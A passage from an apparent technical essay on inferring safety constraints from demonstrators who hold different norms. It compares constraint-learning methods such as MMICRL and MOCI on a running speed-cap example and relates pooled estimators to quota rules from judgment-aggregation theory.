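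*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* fixes the limit in advance and learns what each action costs. It alternates between finding the most rewarding policy under the current costs and raising the costs of the policies found so far, while keeping the experts' average cost within the limit. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1, and fast drivers make 10 per cent of trips. If every speed above 5 costs the maximum of 1, the experts' average cost is 0.0375, which is within the limit. The method can therefore treat speeds 6 to 8 as fully costly, although some experts use them routinely. This remains possible as long as fast drivers make no more than 27 per cent of trips. Because the limit is an average, a car in a hurry could still use those speeds on one trip in ten.

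To speed up learning, the method also gives less weight to the learner's trips that resemble an expert's, so that it does not raise the cost of expert behaviour. A trip counts as similar if its log-probability under a model of the expert data lies within one standard deviation of the experts' mean. In the speed example, trips above 5 fail this test at any fast share below 100 per cent, because they make up less than half of the pooled trips, and when a quantity takes only two values, the rarer one always lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. The learner's trips at 8 therefore keep their full weight, which raises the cost of that speed even when nearly everybody accepts it.

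### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim et al. treat constraint learning as a game. One player chooses a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other chooses the constraint c that makes the policy look worst compared with the expert, by maximising

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

where J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π and π_E is the expert's policy. For a single task, they let the policy incur as much cost as the expert does. They prove that some policy produced by this game is at least as rewarding as the expert and, apart from a small error, at least as safe.

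With pooled demonstrations, "as safe as the expert" means as safe as the pool on average. If every trip above 5 carries a penalty of 1 and fast drivers make 10 per cent of trips, the policy may exceed 5 on 3.75 per cent of trips, a quota that neither group would describe as its norm.

In the multi-task version, each task has its own policy and known reward, but all tasks share one constraint. The constraint player sums the cost differences across tasks. The preliminary step that discards constraints the experts violate also uses totals, removing a constraint only if the experts' total cost under it is positive on some task.

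Costs can range from −1 to 1, so a slow trip can offset a fast one. Suppose a constraint assigns −1 to speeds 1 to 5 and +1 to higher speeds, and all drivers go as fast as their norms allow. If a task includes both groups and fast drivers make a fraction f of the trips, the average cost is 2f − 1, so the algorithm keeps the constraint unless f exceeds one half. If the analyst treats the fast drivers' trips as a separate task, their average cost is +1 and the algorithm discards the constraint, however few of them there are. The result therefore depends on how the analyst sorts trips into tasks as well as on group size. Even when the algorithm keeps the constraint, it requires only an average cost of zero or less, so a car could exceed 5 on half its trips.

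Kim et al. tested the multi-task version on a simulated robot that had to reach ten different goals in a maze. The robot could pass through walls for a penalty, and the experts treated every wall as a constraint. A network trained on one goal inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze. Kim et al. drew the inferred walls by applying a confidence threshold to the network's output. If the experts had disagreed about a wall, the choice of threshold could have determined whether it appeared.

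### What a posterior over constraints shows

Bayesian methods return a probability for each candidate constraint instead of a single answer. The posterior is proportional to the prior probability times the likelihood:

P(C | data) ∝ P(C) × P(data | C)

The posterior measures uncertainty about which single constraint produced all the data. This uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, even if no single constraint produced them all, so two equal groups of demonstrators need not give a posterior split between their two norms.

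Suppose the likelihood is hard and the ten caps have equal prior probabilities. If the highest speed in a list of 20 trips is 8, then a cap of 8 has a probability of about 90 per cent, and caps of 9 and 10 share the rest.

The version that allows 5 per cent random choices can favour either group, but it becomes just as certain. Suppose fast drivers make 30 per cent of trips and each speed appears in the list in exactly its expected proportion. The odds favour a cap of 5 over a cap of 8 by about 70 to 1 after 100 trips, and by about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 1 after 1,000. If fast drivers make 40 per cent of trips instead, the odds after 100 trips favour 8 by about 13,000 to 1, so a modest change in who happened to be recorded can move the analyst from near-certainty about one norm to near-certainty about the other.

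In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) deliberately build the assumption of a shared norm into the learner. Their agents harvest apples and clean a river in a simulated world. Each agent assumes that the others follow the same norms while pursuing their own interests, so a newcomer can combine evidence from everyone it watches. It learns most of the norms within 300 steps.

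In one experiment, a newcomer considered 68 candidate norms while watching three experienced agents who all followed the same five norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95. Between a quarter of the way through the experiment and the end, the share of true norms that the newcomer had learned rose from 25 to 83 per cent, but the share of its learned norms that were true fell from 47 to 32 per cent. More data made it confident of more false norms, some of which described situations that the experienced agents avoided for unrelated reasons, and some of which overlapped with true norms.

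The overlap causes trouble because the learner updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force. Mixed demonstrators can make this worse. Suppose a learner tests each speed cap against having no norm, and assumes that drivers are about 150 times less likely to choose a speed that breaks the cap. With equal groups, it rejects caps of 5 and 6 because too many trips exceed them. But only 6 per cent of trips exceed 7, compared with 30 per cent for drivers with no norm, so it accepts a cap of 7, which nobody in the population has. Starting from even odds, the probability of that cap passes 0.95 after about 70 trips, and after 200 trips the odds are about 3,900 to 1.

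*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to representing disagreement. In its driving example, the permissibility of a trajectory is the fraction of people who would judge it safe. The method uses the data to form a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a fraction. The analyst chooses a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and the method uses the highest value that the true fraction exceeds with that probability.

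If this worked like an opinion poll, one approval among ten people would give a value of about 5 per cent, and 100 approvals among 1,000 would give about 9 per cent. With more answers, the value would approach the true 10 per cent, not 100 per cent. The confidence level describes how well the analyst knows the fraction, but the analyst still has to decide what fraction is enough.

Unlike a poll answer, a driver's choice to travel at 5 does not show whether the driver considers 8 safe. The method also assumes that every recorded trajectory is acceptable. It guarantees, at the chosen confidence level, a constraint at least as strict as the true one. When people have different norms, this guarantee has no clear meaning until somebody decides whose norm counts as true.

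Subramanian and colleagues also suggest collecting more demonstrations when a policy's reward under the inferred constraint is too low, because more data allow a looser constraint at the same confidence. This removes unnecessary caution when demonstrators share a norm, but when their norms differ, an analyst who keeps collecting until the car is fast enough may stop only once the fast drivers' trips have loosened the constraint.

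### Constraints folded into rewards

Two recent approaches avoid a yes-or-no constraint by changing the reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare learning an explicit cost with adding a correction Δr to the known reward until the expert's behaviour is optimal. They prove that the correction needs fewer samples. The difference between the two sample bounds includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Both analyses assume a single expert.

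Suppose the reward equals the speed, cautious drivers always travel at 5, and fast drivers always travel at 8. For the pool to count as one optimal expert, the correction has to make 5 and 8 equally good, so it subtracts 3 more units from 8 than from 5. The correction is the same at any group size, so a single fast trip is enough to make 8 acceptable with this penalty. If a later task doubles the value of speed, the same correction leaves 8 ahead by 3 units, and the car always chooses 8. Yue and colleagues prove more generally that a correction that used to keep a policy safe can stop doing so when the reward or the environment changes.

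The explicit cost depends on group size in a stranger way. Under Yue and colleagues' conditions, an action the expert never takes must carry extra cost if its reward exceeds the expert's average. The pool's average reward is 5 + 3f, where f is the fast drivers' share of trips. When f is 10 per cent, the average is 5.3, so speeds 6 and 7 count as violations, while speed 8 does not because some drivers used it. Speed 6 becomes acceptable when f reaches one third, and speed 7 when f reaches two thirds.

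Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object that multiplying permissibility along a trajectory is too strict, because one doubtful step can condemn the whole trip. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges one state at a time and never outputs a constraint. A classifier, trained on equal batches of demonstrations and the policy's own experience, estimates the probability φ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The value of being in a state then mixes the task reward with a safety penalty:

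φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × log φ

SafeQIL therefore has no group share at which speed 8 becomes allowed. Instead, the share determines how much task reward a trip at 8 must yield to be worth taking. Suppose the policy's experience is uniform over the ten speeds and a trip at 5 yields 1 unit of task reward. A trip at 8 must then yield about 22 units if fast drivers make 10 per cent of trips, and about 2.7 if the groups are equal. This calculation leaves out another part of the algorithm, which discourages it from valuing unfamiliar states more highly than the nearest demonstrated ones.

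Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with other methods on four simulated robot tasks, using 40 human demonstrations for each. The demonstrators incurred no safety cost. On one navigation task, SafeQIL's average cost was 34, compared with 49 for a standard learner that ignored safety, though SafeQIL also earned much less reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros also ran Anwar and colleagues' method on the same demonstrations with two sets of training parameters. The first run earned an average reward of 23 with a cost of 63, and the second earned slightly less than zero with a cost of 43. If training parameters can change the result this much when every demonstration is safe, a real system could start to permit a minority's behaviour at a share far from the figures in the table.

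## Separating the demonstrators instead of pooling them

All the estimators so far return one constraint for everybody. A *mixture model* instead assumes that each trajectory comes from one of several types of demonstrator, with no label to say which. If type k produces a share πₖ of the trajectories, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = π₁ P(τ | type 1) + … + π_K P(τ | type K)

Under hard constraints, a trip at speed 8 has zero probability if the driver's cap is 5, but the sum over types stays above zero as long as some type allows 8. One fast trip therefore no longer rules out the cautious group's norm. If 90 per cent of trips in the speed example are cautious, a typical list of 100 trips is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as likely under a mixture of caps 5 and 8 as under a single cap of 8.

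Demonstrators can differ in their constraints or in their goals, and the survey by Liu and colleagues treats these as separate problems. It describes several methods for demonstrators who share a constraint but have different goals, but only one, by Qiao and colleagues, for demonstrators with different constraints.

### A constraint for each type

Qiao and colleagues presented Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (MMICRL) at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. The method repeats three steps: sorting the trajectories by type, inferring a constraint for each type, and training a policy under each constraint.

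For the sorting, a neural network estimates the density p(s, a | z), which is how often type z takes action a in state s. The probability that a trajectory belongs to type z is then

p(z | τ) = Π p(s, a | z) / Σ Π p(s, a | z′)

The products run over the steps of the trajectory, and the sum runs over all types z′. The method assigns each trajectory to its most probable type. Different types often behave alike at a given moment, so multiplying over the whole trajectory helps tell them apart. In the speed example, a single choice of speed 4 is only 1.6 times as likely from a cautious driver as from a fast one, but ten independent choices at 5 or below are about 110 times as likely.

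The method relies on a theorem that different policies always produce different long-run frequencies of states and actions. If two types of demonstrator behave differently, enough data can therefore in principle distinguish them.

The formula leaves out the group shares πₖ because it treats all types as equally common. If fast drivers make 90 per cent of trips, a single trip at speed 4 comes from a fast driver about 85 per cent of the time, but the formula still assigns it to the cautious group. The omission matters less for long trajectories, which contain more evidence about which group they came from.

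MMICRL trains its density network on trips generated by its own policies, then uses the network to sort the recordings by which policy they resemble most. In the first round the policies are untrained, so the types have to develop from whatever small differences the policies start with.

The second step applies the soft permissibility update of Anwar and colleagues to each type separately, using only the recordings assigned to that type.

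In the third step, each policy receives the task reward plus a bonus, α log p(z | τ), for trajectories that make its type easy to recognise. This bonus can exaggerate the difference between nested norms. Suppose the density network already describes both groups of drivers correctly, all speeds earn the same reward, and the bonus has the same weight as the policy's preference for randomness. The fast type's policy then exceeds speed 5 on about 61 per cent of trips, compared with 37.5 per cent for real fast drivers, because only speeds above 5 clearly mark a driver as fast. Later constraint updates could offset some of this exaggeration.

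Qiao and colleagues found the bonus hard to balance against the reward, since it heavily penalises any trajectory to which the density network assigns a low probability. The full version of MMICRL replaces the bonus with a *contrastive* term. For each type, the algorithm collects state-action pairs that are common for that type and rare for the others. It then rewards a policy for resembling its own type's pairs more than the other types', which still favours distinctive behaviour.

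### Robots with opposite constraints

Qiao and colleagues first tested MMICRL on four settings of a seven-by-seven grid. Three settings had two types of demonstrator and the fourth had three. Every demonstrator tried to reach the end point in as few steps as possible while avoiding the cells forbidden to its type. MMICRL produced separate routes for each type that were close to the demonstrated ones. Two methods that pooled the data, a plain classifier and the neural version of maximum entropy, recovered only one type of constraint in each setting.

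They then used four simulated robots. In each environment, one type of robot moved forward and had to avoid an area behind it, while the other moved backward and had to avoid an area in front. The table gives the share of test runs that broke the constraint, first for the forward type and then for the backward type.

| Robot | Forbidden positions | Pooled classifier | Pooled maximum entropy | MMICRL |
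|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | x ≤ −3; x ≥ 3 | 100%; 67% | 100%; 50% | 0%; 0% |
| Ant | x ≤ −3; x ≥ 3 | 33%; 67% | 0%; 67% | 0%; 0% |
| Swimmer | x ≤ −0.01; x ≥ 0.01 | 62%; 100% | 79%; 100% | 55%; 28% |
| Walker | x ≤ −0.1; x ≥ 0.1 | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% | 31%; 25% |

MMICRL did much better than the pooled methods on Half-Cheetah and Ant. It was also better on Swimmer and Walker, but still broke the constraints in a quarter to a half of runs. The limits for these two robots are so close to zero that a small wobble could take them over either limit if they start near zero. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, so one seed can move it by as much as 33 percentage points.

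Modelling several types was not enough to get these results. A variant that identified types from single state-action pairs broke the constraints in 25 and 93 per cent of Half-Cheetah runs. Another variant, which kept MMICRL's sorting but replaced the contrastive term with the original bonus, broke them in 33 and 34 per cent. Part of the improvement on Half-Cheetah therefore came from how MMICRL trains its policies, so comparing it with the pooled methods cannot measure the benefit of separate constraints alone.

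Qiao and colleagues also randomly mislabelled 20 per cent of the recordings in the first round of training, which had little effect on MMICRL's final results. The algorithm sorts the recordings again in every round, so this tests whether it can recover from early labelling errors, but not how it performs when two types of demonstrator remain hard to tell apart.

The last test used German highway recordings and is the only one with norms that clearly nest. One type of car had to keep at least 20 metres from the vehicle ahead, and the other at least 40. In all four settings, MMICRL's first policy always kept more than 20 metres, and its second mostly kept more than 40. Qiao and colleagues describe this as a preliminary study of whether their method can tell the two types apart. A comparison with pooled estimators would have been informative because, under a hard likelihood, they should allow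 every car a gap of 20 metres.

### Why the pooled baselines seemed to follow one group

The first type of robot has a norm that allows every position above −3, and the second type has one that allows every position below 3, so at least one norm allows each position on the track. Scobee and Sastry's rule would therefore forbid neither type's forbidden area if applied to the pooled recordings. In the grids, however, the pooled methods seemed to recover one group's constraint rather than this looser one.

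The grid results may not contradict the prediction, because the plotted routes show what a policy does and are only indirect evidence of what its constraint allows. Suppose one group always passes an obstacle on the left, the other always passes it on the right, and both routes are the same length. A policy has no reason to alternate between the routes under a pooled constraint that allows both. If it always goes left, its route looks the same as that of a policy forbidden to go right. Qiao and colleagues attribute the single route to a "single, unified constraint", which could be a constraint that allows both routes.

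The training procedure could also produce a one-sided constraint. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* criticises neural maximum-entropy methods for pushing every state the policy visits towards "forbidden" while pushing every demonstrated state towards "allowed". If half the recordings go left and half go right, but the current policy always goes left, the net push towards "allowed" is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the left route and +0.5 for the right. The next policy may therefore go right, which reverses both signs. If training stopped during this cycle, the learned constraint would allow one route and forbid the other, and the stopping time would determine which one was forbidden.

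Soft permissibility also depends on group size and a cut-off, so it need not match the prediction for hard likelihood.

The robot results are no easier to interpret. On Walker, the pooled methods broke both constraints in every run, as we would expect if the inferred constraint forbade nothing. But the limits are only 0.1 from zero, and a method that had failed to learn could produce the same figures. On Ant, pooled maximum entropy never broke the first constraint and broke the second in 67 per cent of runs. Either it learned the first group's norm, or it learned no norm and the robot usually ran forward anyway. To settle this, a researcher would have to look at the permissibility the network assigns to each position.

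### One constraint and several goals

Shah and colleagues (May 2026) make the opposite assumption with their algorithm, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI). Everyone has the same constraint C, but each type k has its own reward weights wₖ, such as a high value for grass or for rocks. The probability of a trajectory is

P(τ) = Σ πₖ exp(R_k(τ)) / Z(C, wₖ) if C allows τ, and 0 if it does not

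MOCI fits this model by *expectation-maximisation*, a standard way to estimate a mixture without labels. It alternates between guessing who produced each trajectory and updating the model on the basis of those guesses:

1. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that each type produced it, given the current weights, shares and constraint.
2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities.
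3. Adjust each type's reward weights until the model's trajectories cross each kind of terrain about as often as the recorded ones do. A trajectory that is 80 per cent likely to belong to a type counts for 0.8 in that type's average.
4. Look through the states that no demonstrator visited and forbid the one that raises the likelihood most. Repeat until the gain falls below a threshold, then return to step 1.

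MOCI can assign a trajectory partly to more than one group, whereas MMICRL places each trajectory wholly in one. In the six-by-six test grid, MOCI learned that one type of demonstrator favoured grass and the other rocks.

To see whether the mixture helps, Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with one type and with two on the same mixed recordings, and repeated this for 50 random datasets. They used the F1 score to measure how well it found the forbidden states. This score combines the share of inferred prohibitions that are real with the share of real prohibitions that the method finds, and its maximum is 1.

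| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.891 | 0.907 |
| Inferred prohibitions that are real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Real prohibitions found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Harmless states wrongly forbidden | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The standard deviations of the F1 scores across datasets were 0.155 and 0.129, roughly ten times the gap between the averages. Shah and colleagues report that the two-type model fits the trajectories better by a statistically significant margin, but they say only that the effects on the constraint scores were in a favourable direction.

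The small difference follows from step 4. Adding a second type to the model changes which unvisited states clear the threshold, but not which states are unvisited. Pooling people with different goals should therefore do little harm when inferring a hard constraint they all share. It can even help, as Kim et al. found, because people with different goals leave fewer harmless places unvisited.

None of this carries over to people with different norms. To recover those, MOCI would need a separate constraint for each type.

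In a second comparison, on a five-by-five grid, MOCI's constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Neither of those methods models several types. But in the 50-dataset test, MOCI's error was also 0.027 with only one type and 0.023 with two, so separating the types probably explains little of its advantage. Another possible explanation is that MOCI learns the reward weights from the data, which it does even with one type.

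These results come from small grids, where 20 trajectories can cover much of the space. With 20 trajectories, the rate of false prohibitions rose slightly as the grid grew from 25 to 100 states. In a city, where any set of recordings leaves most places unvisited, the number of types might matter more, because the model would have to evaluate many more candidates based on what each type had reason to do.

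### What the recordings cannot separate

MMICRL attributes differences in behaviour to norms, and MOCI attributes them to goals. The recordings do not always favour one explanation over the other.

In the speed example with equal groups, exactly the same pooled list would result if 81.25 per cent of drivers allowed only speeds 1 to 5 and 18.75 per cent allowed only 6 to 8, two norms that share no speeds. It would also result if every driver allowed 1 to 8 but liked each slow speed 2.6 times as much as each fast one. If each driver appears once, at one speed, no amount of data can distinguish these explanations from the true one.

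Two trips by each driver are enough to tell the explanations apart:

| Two trips by one driver | Caps of 5 and 8 | Only 1 to 5, or only 6 to 8 | One norm, slow speeds preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 5 or below | 69.5% | 81.25% | 66.0% |
| One at 5 or below, one above | 23.4% | 0% | 30.5% |
| Both above 5 | 7.0% | 18.75% | 3.5% |

An analyst who wants to separate norms therefore needs either records that link each driver's trips or long trajectories in which the driver has several chances to go fast. A long trip does not help if traffic holds everyone below speed 6 throughout.

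Demonstrators' behaviour doesn't reveal a norm that never *binds*, meaning one that never stops them from doing what they would otherwise have done. On a congested road where no car can exceed speed 4, cautious and fast drivers behave identically. Qiao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that different types never share a policy. The theorem behind their method links behaviour to policies, and two norms can lead to the same policy. An analyst who concluded from the congested road that there is only one type of driver could be badly wrong about how drivers behave on an empty motorway.

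Separating the demonstrators can lead to the opposite mistake. In Shah and colleagues' recordings, some demonstrators walked on grass and others on rocks. MMICRL gives every type the same task reward and a separate constraint, so if it were applied to these recordings, it might wrongly infer that the first group is forbidden to walk on rocks and the second on grass.

Dislike can be very hard to distinguish from prohibition. Suppose a driver has no cap below 8 but dislikes speeds above 5 enough to divide exp(R) by e⁵, or about 148. This driver exceeds 5 on about 0.4 per cent of trips, so there is a 67 per cent chance that 100 recorded trips include none above 5. The driver would then look just like someone with a cap of 5. But in an emergency that makes a fast trip worth 6 more units of reward, this driver exceeds 5 about 62 per cent of the time, while a driver with a hard cap of 5 still never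 does. We would therefore learn more about norms from recordings of situations with different stakes than from more recordings of ordinary trips.

MOCI uses a threshold to decide whether a tile the demonstrators avoided is a wall or a passable tile they disliked. Shah and colleagues warn that the algorithm will treat disliked tiles as walls if the threshold is too low and miss real walls if it is too high. In their grid, MOCI both forbade the water and gave it a negative weight in each type's reward. The ban alone is enough to explain why nobody entered the water, so the recordings offer little evidence about whether anyone also disliked it.

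Methods that learn the reward and the constraint together face the same ambiguity. One approach that Liu and colleagues describe gets a unique answer by assuming that both are weighted sums of known features. That answer is unique only for the chosen features, so an analyst who chose different ones could reach a different answer.

### How many types?

The analyst also has to specify the number of types for both methods. If that number is too low, the method merges some groups and infers a single constraint for each merged group. For example, if three groups have caps of 5, 7 and 8 and a two-type model merges the last two, hard likelihood gives both a cap of 8.

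Adding types never makes the best fit worse, so fit alone is not enough to choose the number of types. A model with eight types, each always driving at one speed, reproduces the pooled list of single trips perfectly without describing any actual driver. In the extreme, every trajectory gets its own type, whose constraint allows only what that trajectory contains.

Analysts usually penalise extra parameters when choosing the number of types, but the penalty can make them miss real types. In the 50-dataset test, adding the second type raised the log-likelihood by an average of 0.033 per trajectory. If each dataset had 20 trajectories, as in the main experiment, the total gain was about 0.7. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, requires a gain of at least 1 for each extra parameter. The second type adds five parameters (four terrain weights and a group share),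 so the rule would have required a gain of at least 5 and chosen one type even though there were two.

Shah and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed number of types with a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that can add types as needed to fit the data. This would avoid choosing two or three arbitrarily, but it requires assumptions about how readily new types appear. It would also count types of behaviour, and one norm can produce several.

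### When one norm looks like two

Even drivers with the same norm and goal can appear to have different norms if their vehicles differ. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *failure set*, the states in which something has already gone wrong, from the *backward reachable tube*, all the states from which failure is unavoidable. A car one metre from a tree at full speed is already in the tube, but it doesn't enter the failure set until it hits the tree.

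Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policy for avoiding the failure set is also the best policy for avoiding the tube, which is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. We therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations which of the two the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference returns the tube. The proof assumes that the demonstrator chooses randomly enough to visit every state from which failure can still be avoided, so the only states missing from the data are those in the tube.

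The tube depends on the vehicle. Suppose a car and a truck are each travelling at 25 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and cannot swerve. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the truck at 4 m/s², the car needs about 39 metres to stop and the truck needs 78. At 60 metres, only the car can still avoid a collision. Careful car drivers will therefore sometimes be that close at that speed, but careful truck drivers never will. A method that separates drivers into types could infer two norms about distance, even though all the drivers follow the same rule against hitting anything.

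Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated vehicle that had to steer around a circular obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. From about 200 demonstrations for each, Kim et al.'s algorithm learned a larger forbidden area for the less agile version. Both areas resembled the tubes that a standard solver calculated directly, but had errors where there were few demonstrations.

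Pooling might help in this case. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint for each vehicle and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. This removes differences between the vehicles and brings the result closer to the true failure set. Hard maximum-entropy inference performs the same intersection when it pools demonstrators with different norms. Intersecting the forbidden sets removes prohibitions that come from poor brakes, but it also removes those that come from stricter norms, because it uses only what each constraint forbids and not the reason.

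An analyst who knows how well the vehicles brake can check which explanation fits better. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 12.5 metres per second the car needs about 10 metres and the truck about 20. If the recorded gaps shrink to a quarter when traffic slows to half its speed, a shared rule against collisions is a good explanation. If truck drivers keep 40 metres at both speeds, they probably have a norm about the gap itself. Real drivers also allow for their reaction time, so their gaps would match these predictions less closely.

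The source of the difference matters when someone transfers a constraint to another vehicle. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from a very agile vehicle can work for a less agile one if the planner accounts for the second vehicle's limits. A constraint learned from a less agile vehicle makes an agile one needlessly cautious.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested pooled estimators on nested norms while varying group sizes. The experiment would be simple to run. Simulated drivers would all have the same known reward, but some would have a cap of 5 and others a cap of 8. The fast group would make up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of trips, and every estimator would receive the same recordings.

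Under the idealised thresholds for equal rewards, only hard likelihood should return a cap of 8 at a 20 per cent share. At 50 per cent, the reverse divergence and likelihood with a 5 per cent error rate should also return it. Soft permissibility with a cut-off of one half should return it at 70 per cent, and a balanced classifier not until 90 per cent. Retraining the policy can change these thresholds, so each neural method would need to be run both with and without retraining.

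The researchers would have to check the constraint at each speed as well as the resulting policy's behaviour, because a policy with no reason to drive at 8 obeys both caps. They would also need more than three seeds, because if an estimator returns the loose norm half the time, the standard error of its measured rate is about 29 percentage points with three seeds and 9 with 30.

Two control groups would make the results easier to interpret. The drivers in each group would share a norm, but they would have different goals in one group and different brakes in the other. If a mixture method reported two norms in either group, it would be misclassifying something else, such as the difference in goals or brakes, as a difference in norms.

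In the nearest later work, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) learn from choices between pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations. Their simulated users have different goals, such as different target speeds, but all object to the same unsafe states. In some tests, one type of user contributes ten times as much data as each of the others.

Lin and Brown prove that if all users object strongly enough to unsafe states, a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices still ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. They also prove that a large enough majority completely determines the ranking, so pooling may lose the minority's goals. The share that guarantees this control depends on how close together the majority ranks the trajectories that users disagree about. With ten trajectories, the share lies between 50 and 90 per cent.

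Their own method infers the type of user behind each set of choices, learns a behaviour for each type, and trains a planner to switch between these behaviours on a new task. With unequal groups, its average cost was 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the version, on a scale where 1 is the cost of ignoring safety. Combining the pooled reward model with the new task's reward gave an average cost of 0.45 across a range of weightings.

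All these users agreed about safety, but in an appendix Lin and Brown consider users who agree on what is costly and tolerate different total amounts of it. They define the consensus as the most permissive user's limit and show that switching between behaviours can exceed even that. Suppose two behaviours each incur a total cost of 1, one in the first step and the other in the second. Each respects a limit of 1, but a planner that switches from the first to the second after one step incurs a cost of 2. Keeping to one behaviour for the whole trip avoids this but makes the planner less flexible.

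Lin and Brown do not test such users and leave inconsistent safety criteria to future work. If their method separated cautious and fast drivers perfectly, its planner could choose either group's behaviour on each trip. A planner rewarded for speed would always choose the fast group's behaviour, unless someone first decided whose norm it should follow.

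## Pooling as a voting rule over people's values

Using an estimator that returns one constraint for everybody means choosing whose norm to follow. We can treat each demonstrator as voting on whether to forbid an action. Doing the action counts as a vote against the ban, and refraining counts as a vote for it. Estimators differ in how many people must refrain before the ban passes.

*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies voting rules of this kind, which combine people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. A *quota rule* adopts a proposal when at least a set number of people support it, and the number can differ between proposals. Examples include simple majority and a club's requirement that three-quarters of its members support a change to its constitution.

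### The quota behind each estimator

Hard likelihood forbids a behaviour only if nobody does it, so its quota is everyone. Strict exclusion forbids a behaviour if even one person passed it up when it was the better option. The other estimators fall between these two. In the speed example with equal rewards, the quota for banning speeds 6 to 8 ranges from 20 per cent of trips with the balanced classifier to 67 per cent with likelihood at a 5 per cent error rate. An engineer who swaps one estimator for another changes the quota, probably without intending to.

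The quotas also depend on the drivers' motives, whereas the majority required in a parliament doesn't normally depend on how much its members want to do the thing they are voting to ban. The classifier's quota rises to 75 per cent when drivers are in a hurry.

If the norms are nested and every speed has the same quota, the rule always returns somebody's norm. With 100 drivers ordered from the lowest cap to the highest, a quota of 1 selects the first driver's cap, a quota of 100 selects the last driver's, and a simple majority selects the cap of a driver in the middle. Total variation gives a cap of 6 for equal groups, which is no driver's norm. It allows 6 and forbids 7, although the same drivers refrain from both.

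Dietrich and List prove that a rule is a quota rule exactly when it has five properties. It gives an answer for any combination of votes, as long as each person's votes are consistent. It treats all voters alike. Every proposal can pass or fail, depending on the votes. The result on each proposal depends only on the votes on that proposal. An extra vote for a winning proposal never defeats it.

Hard likelihood comes close. It treats all demonstrators alike, and adding one more person who refrains cannot lift a ban. But under Scobee and Sastry's threshold, a ban on something rare can never pass, even if everyone refrains. And if the candidate constraints are speed caps, a trip at speed 8 also permits speeds 6 and 7, whether or not anyone has driven at them.

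Exclusion departs further from a quota rule. The integer program has no solution for some consistent voters, such as two drivers in a hurry, one who stops at 5 and another who stops at 8. It also combined Ann's vote on the school street with Ben's and closed a bridge that neither of them objected to.

### Three roads into town

Suppose three neighbours each drive into town by a different road and avoid the other two roads. Each road is avoided by two of the three neighbours, so majority rule closes all three roads. Nobody can get into town, although each neighbour would have left one road open.

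Dietrich and List begin with a political version of the problem. In a three-member government, a majority denies that a country has weapons of mass destruction. A majority also holds that the government should act against the country if and only if it has such weapons. Yet a majority wants to act, so the majority positions are inconsistent even though each member's own views are consistent.

They show how high a quota must be to prevent this. Let n be the number of people. Let z be the size of the largest set of judgments that conflict as a set but stop conflicting if the group drops any one of them. If every proposal has the same quota m, the group's judgments are sure to be consistent exactly when

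m > n − n/z

At least one road has to stay open, so any two of the three bans can hold together, but not all three. This makes z equal to 3, and the quota must exceed two-thirds. With three neighbours, all three must agree, and with 30, at least 21 must. With ten roads, the quota would have to exceed 90 per cent.

Unanimity passes the test for any number of roads. Each of the three roads has a user, so all three stay open, and hard likelihood gives the same answer. But as Dietrich and List point out, a group that requires unanimity for every judgment often reaches none. The neighbours are not unanimous in either banning or approving any road. In the speed example, requiring unanimity both to allow and to forbid a speed would allow 1 to 5, forbid 9 and 10, and leave 6 to 8 undecided. Hard likelihood counts the undecided speeds as allowed, while an estimator that learns the strictest norm counts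 them as forbidden.

A group can also avoid the contradiction by voting on the roads one at a time and treating earlier results as binding. A majority closes the first two roads, and the third stays open because one has to, so whoever sets the order chooses which one stays open. Dietrich and List show that in a case like this, only requiring unanimity makes the order irrelevant. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search also adopts its bans one at a time, but a single person using a road is enough to block a ban on it, whatever the order.

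The quotas for the three roads need not be equal. With 100 voters, Dietrich and List's general condition is that the three quotas add up to more than 200. Suppose one road runs past a school, and the town wants a single vote to be enough to close it. Each of the other two roads can then close only if all 100 people vote to close it.

### The best case for each extreme

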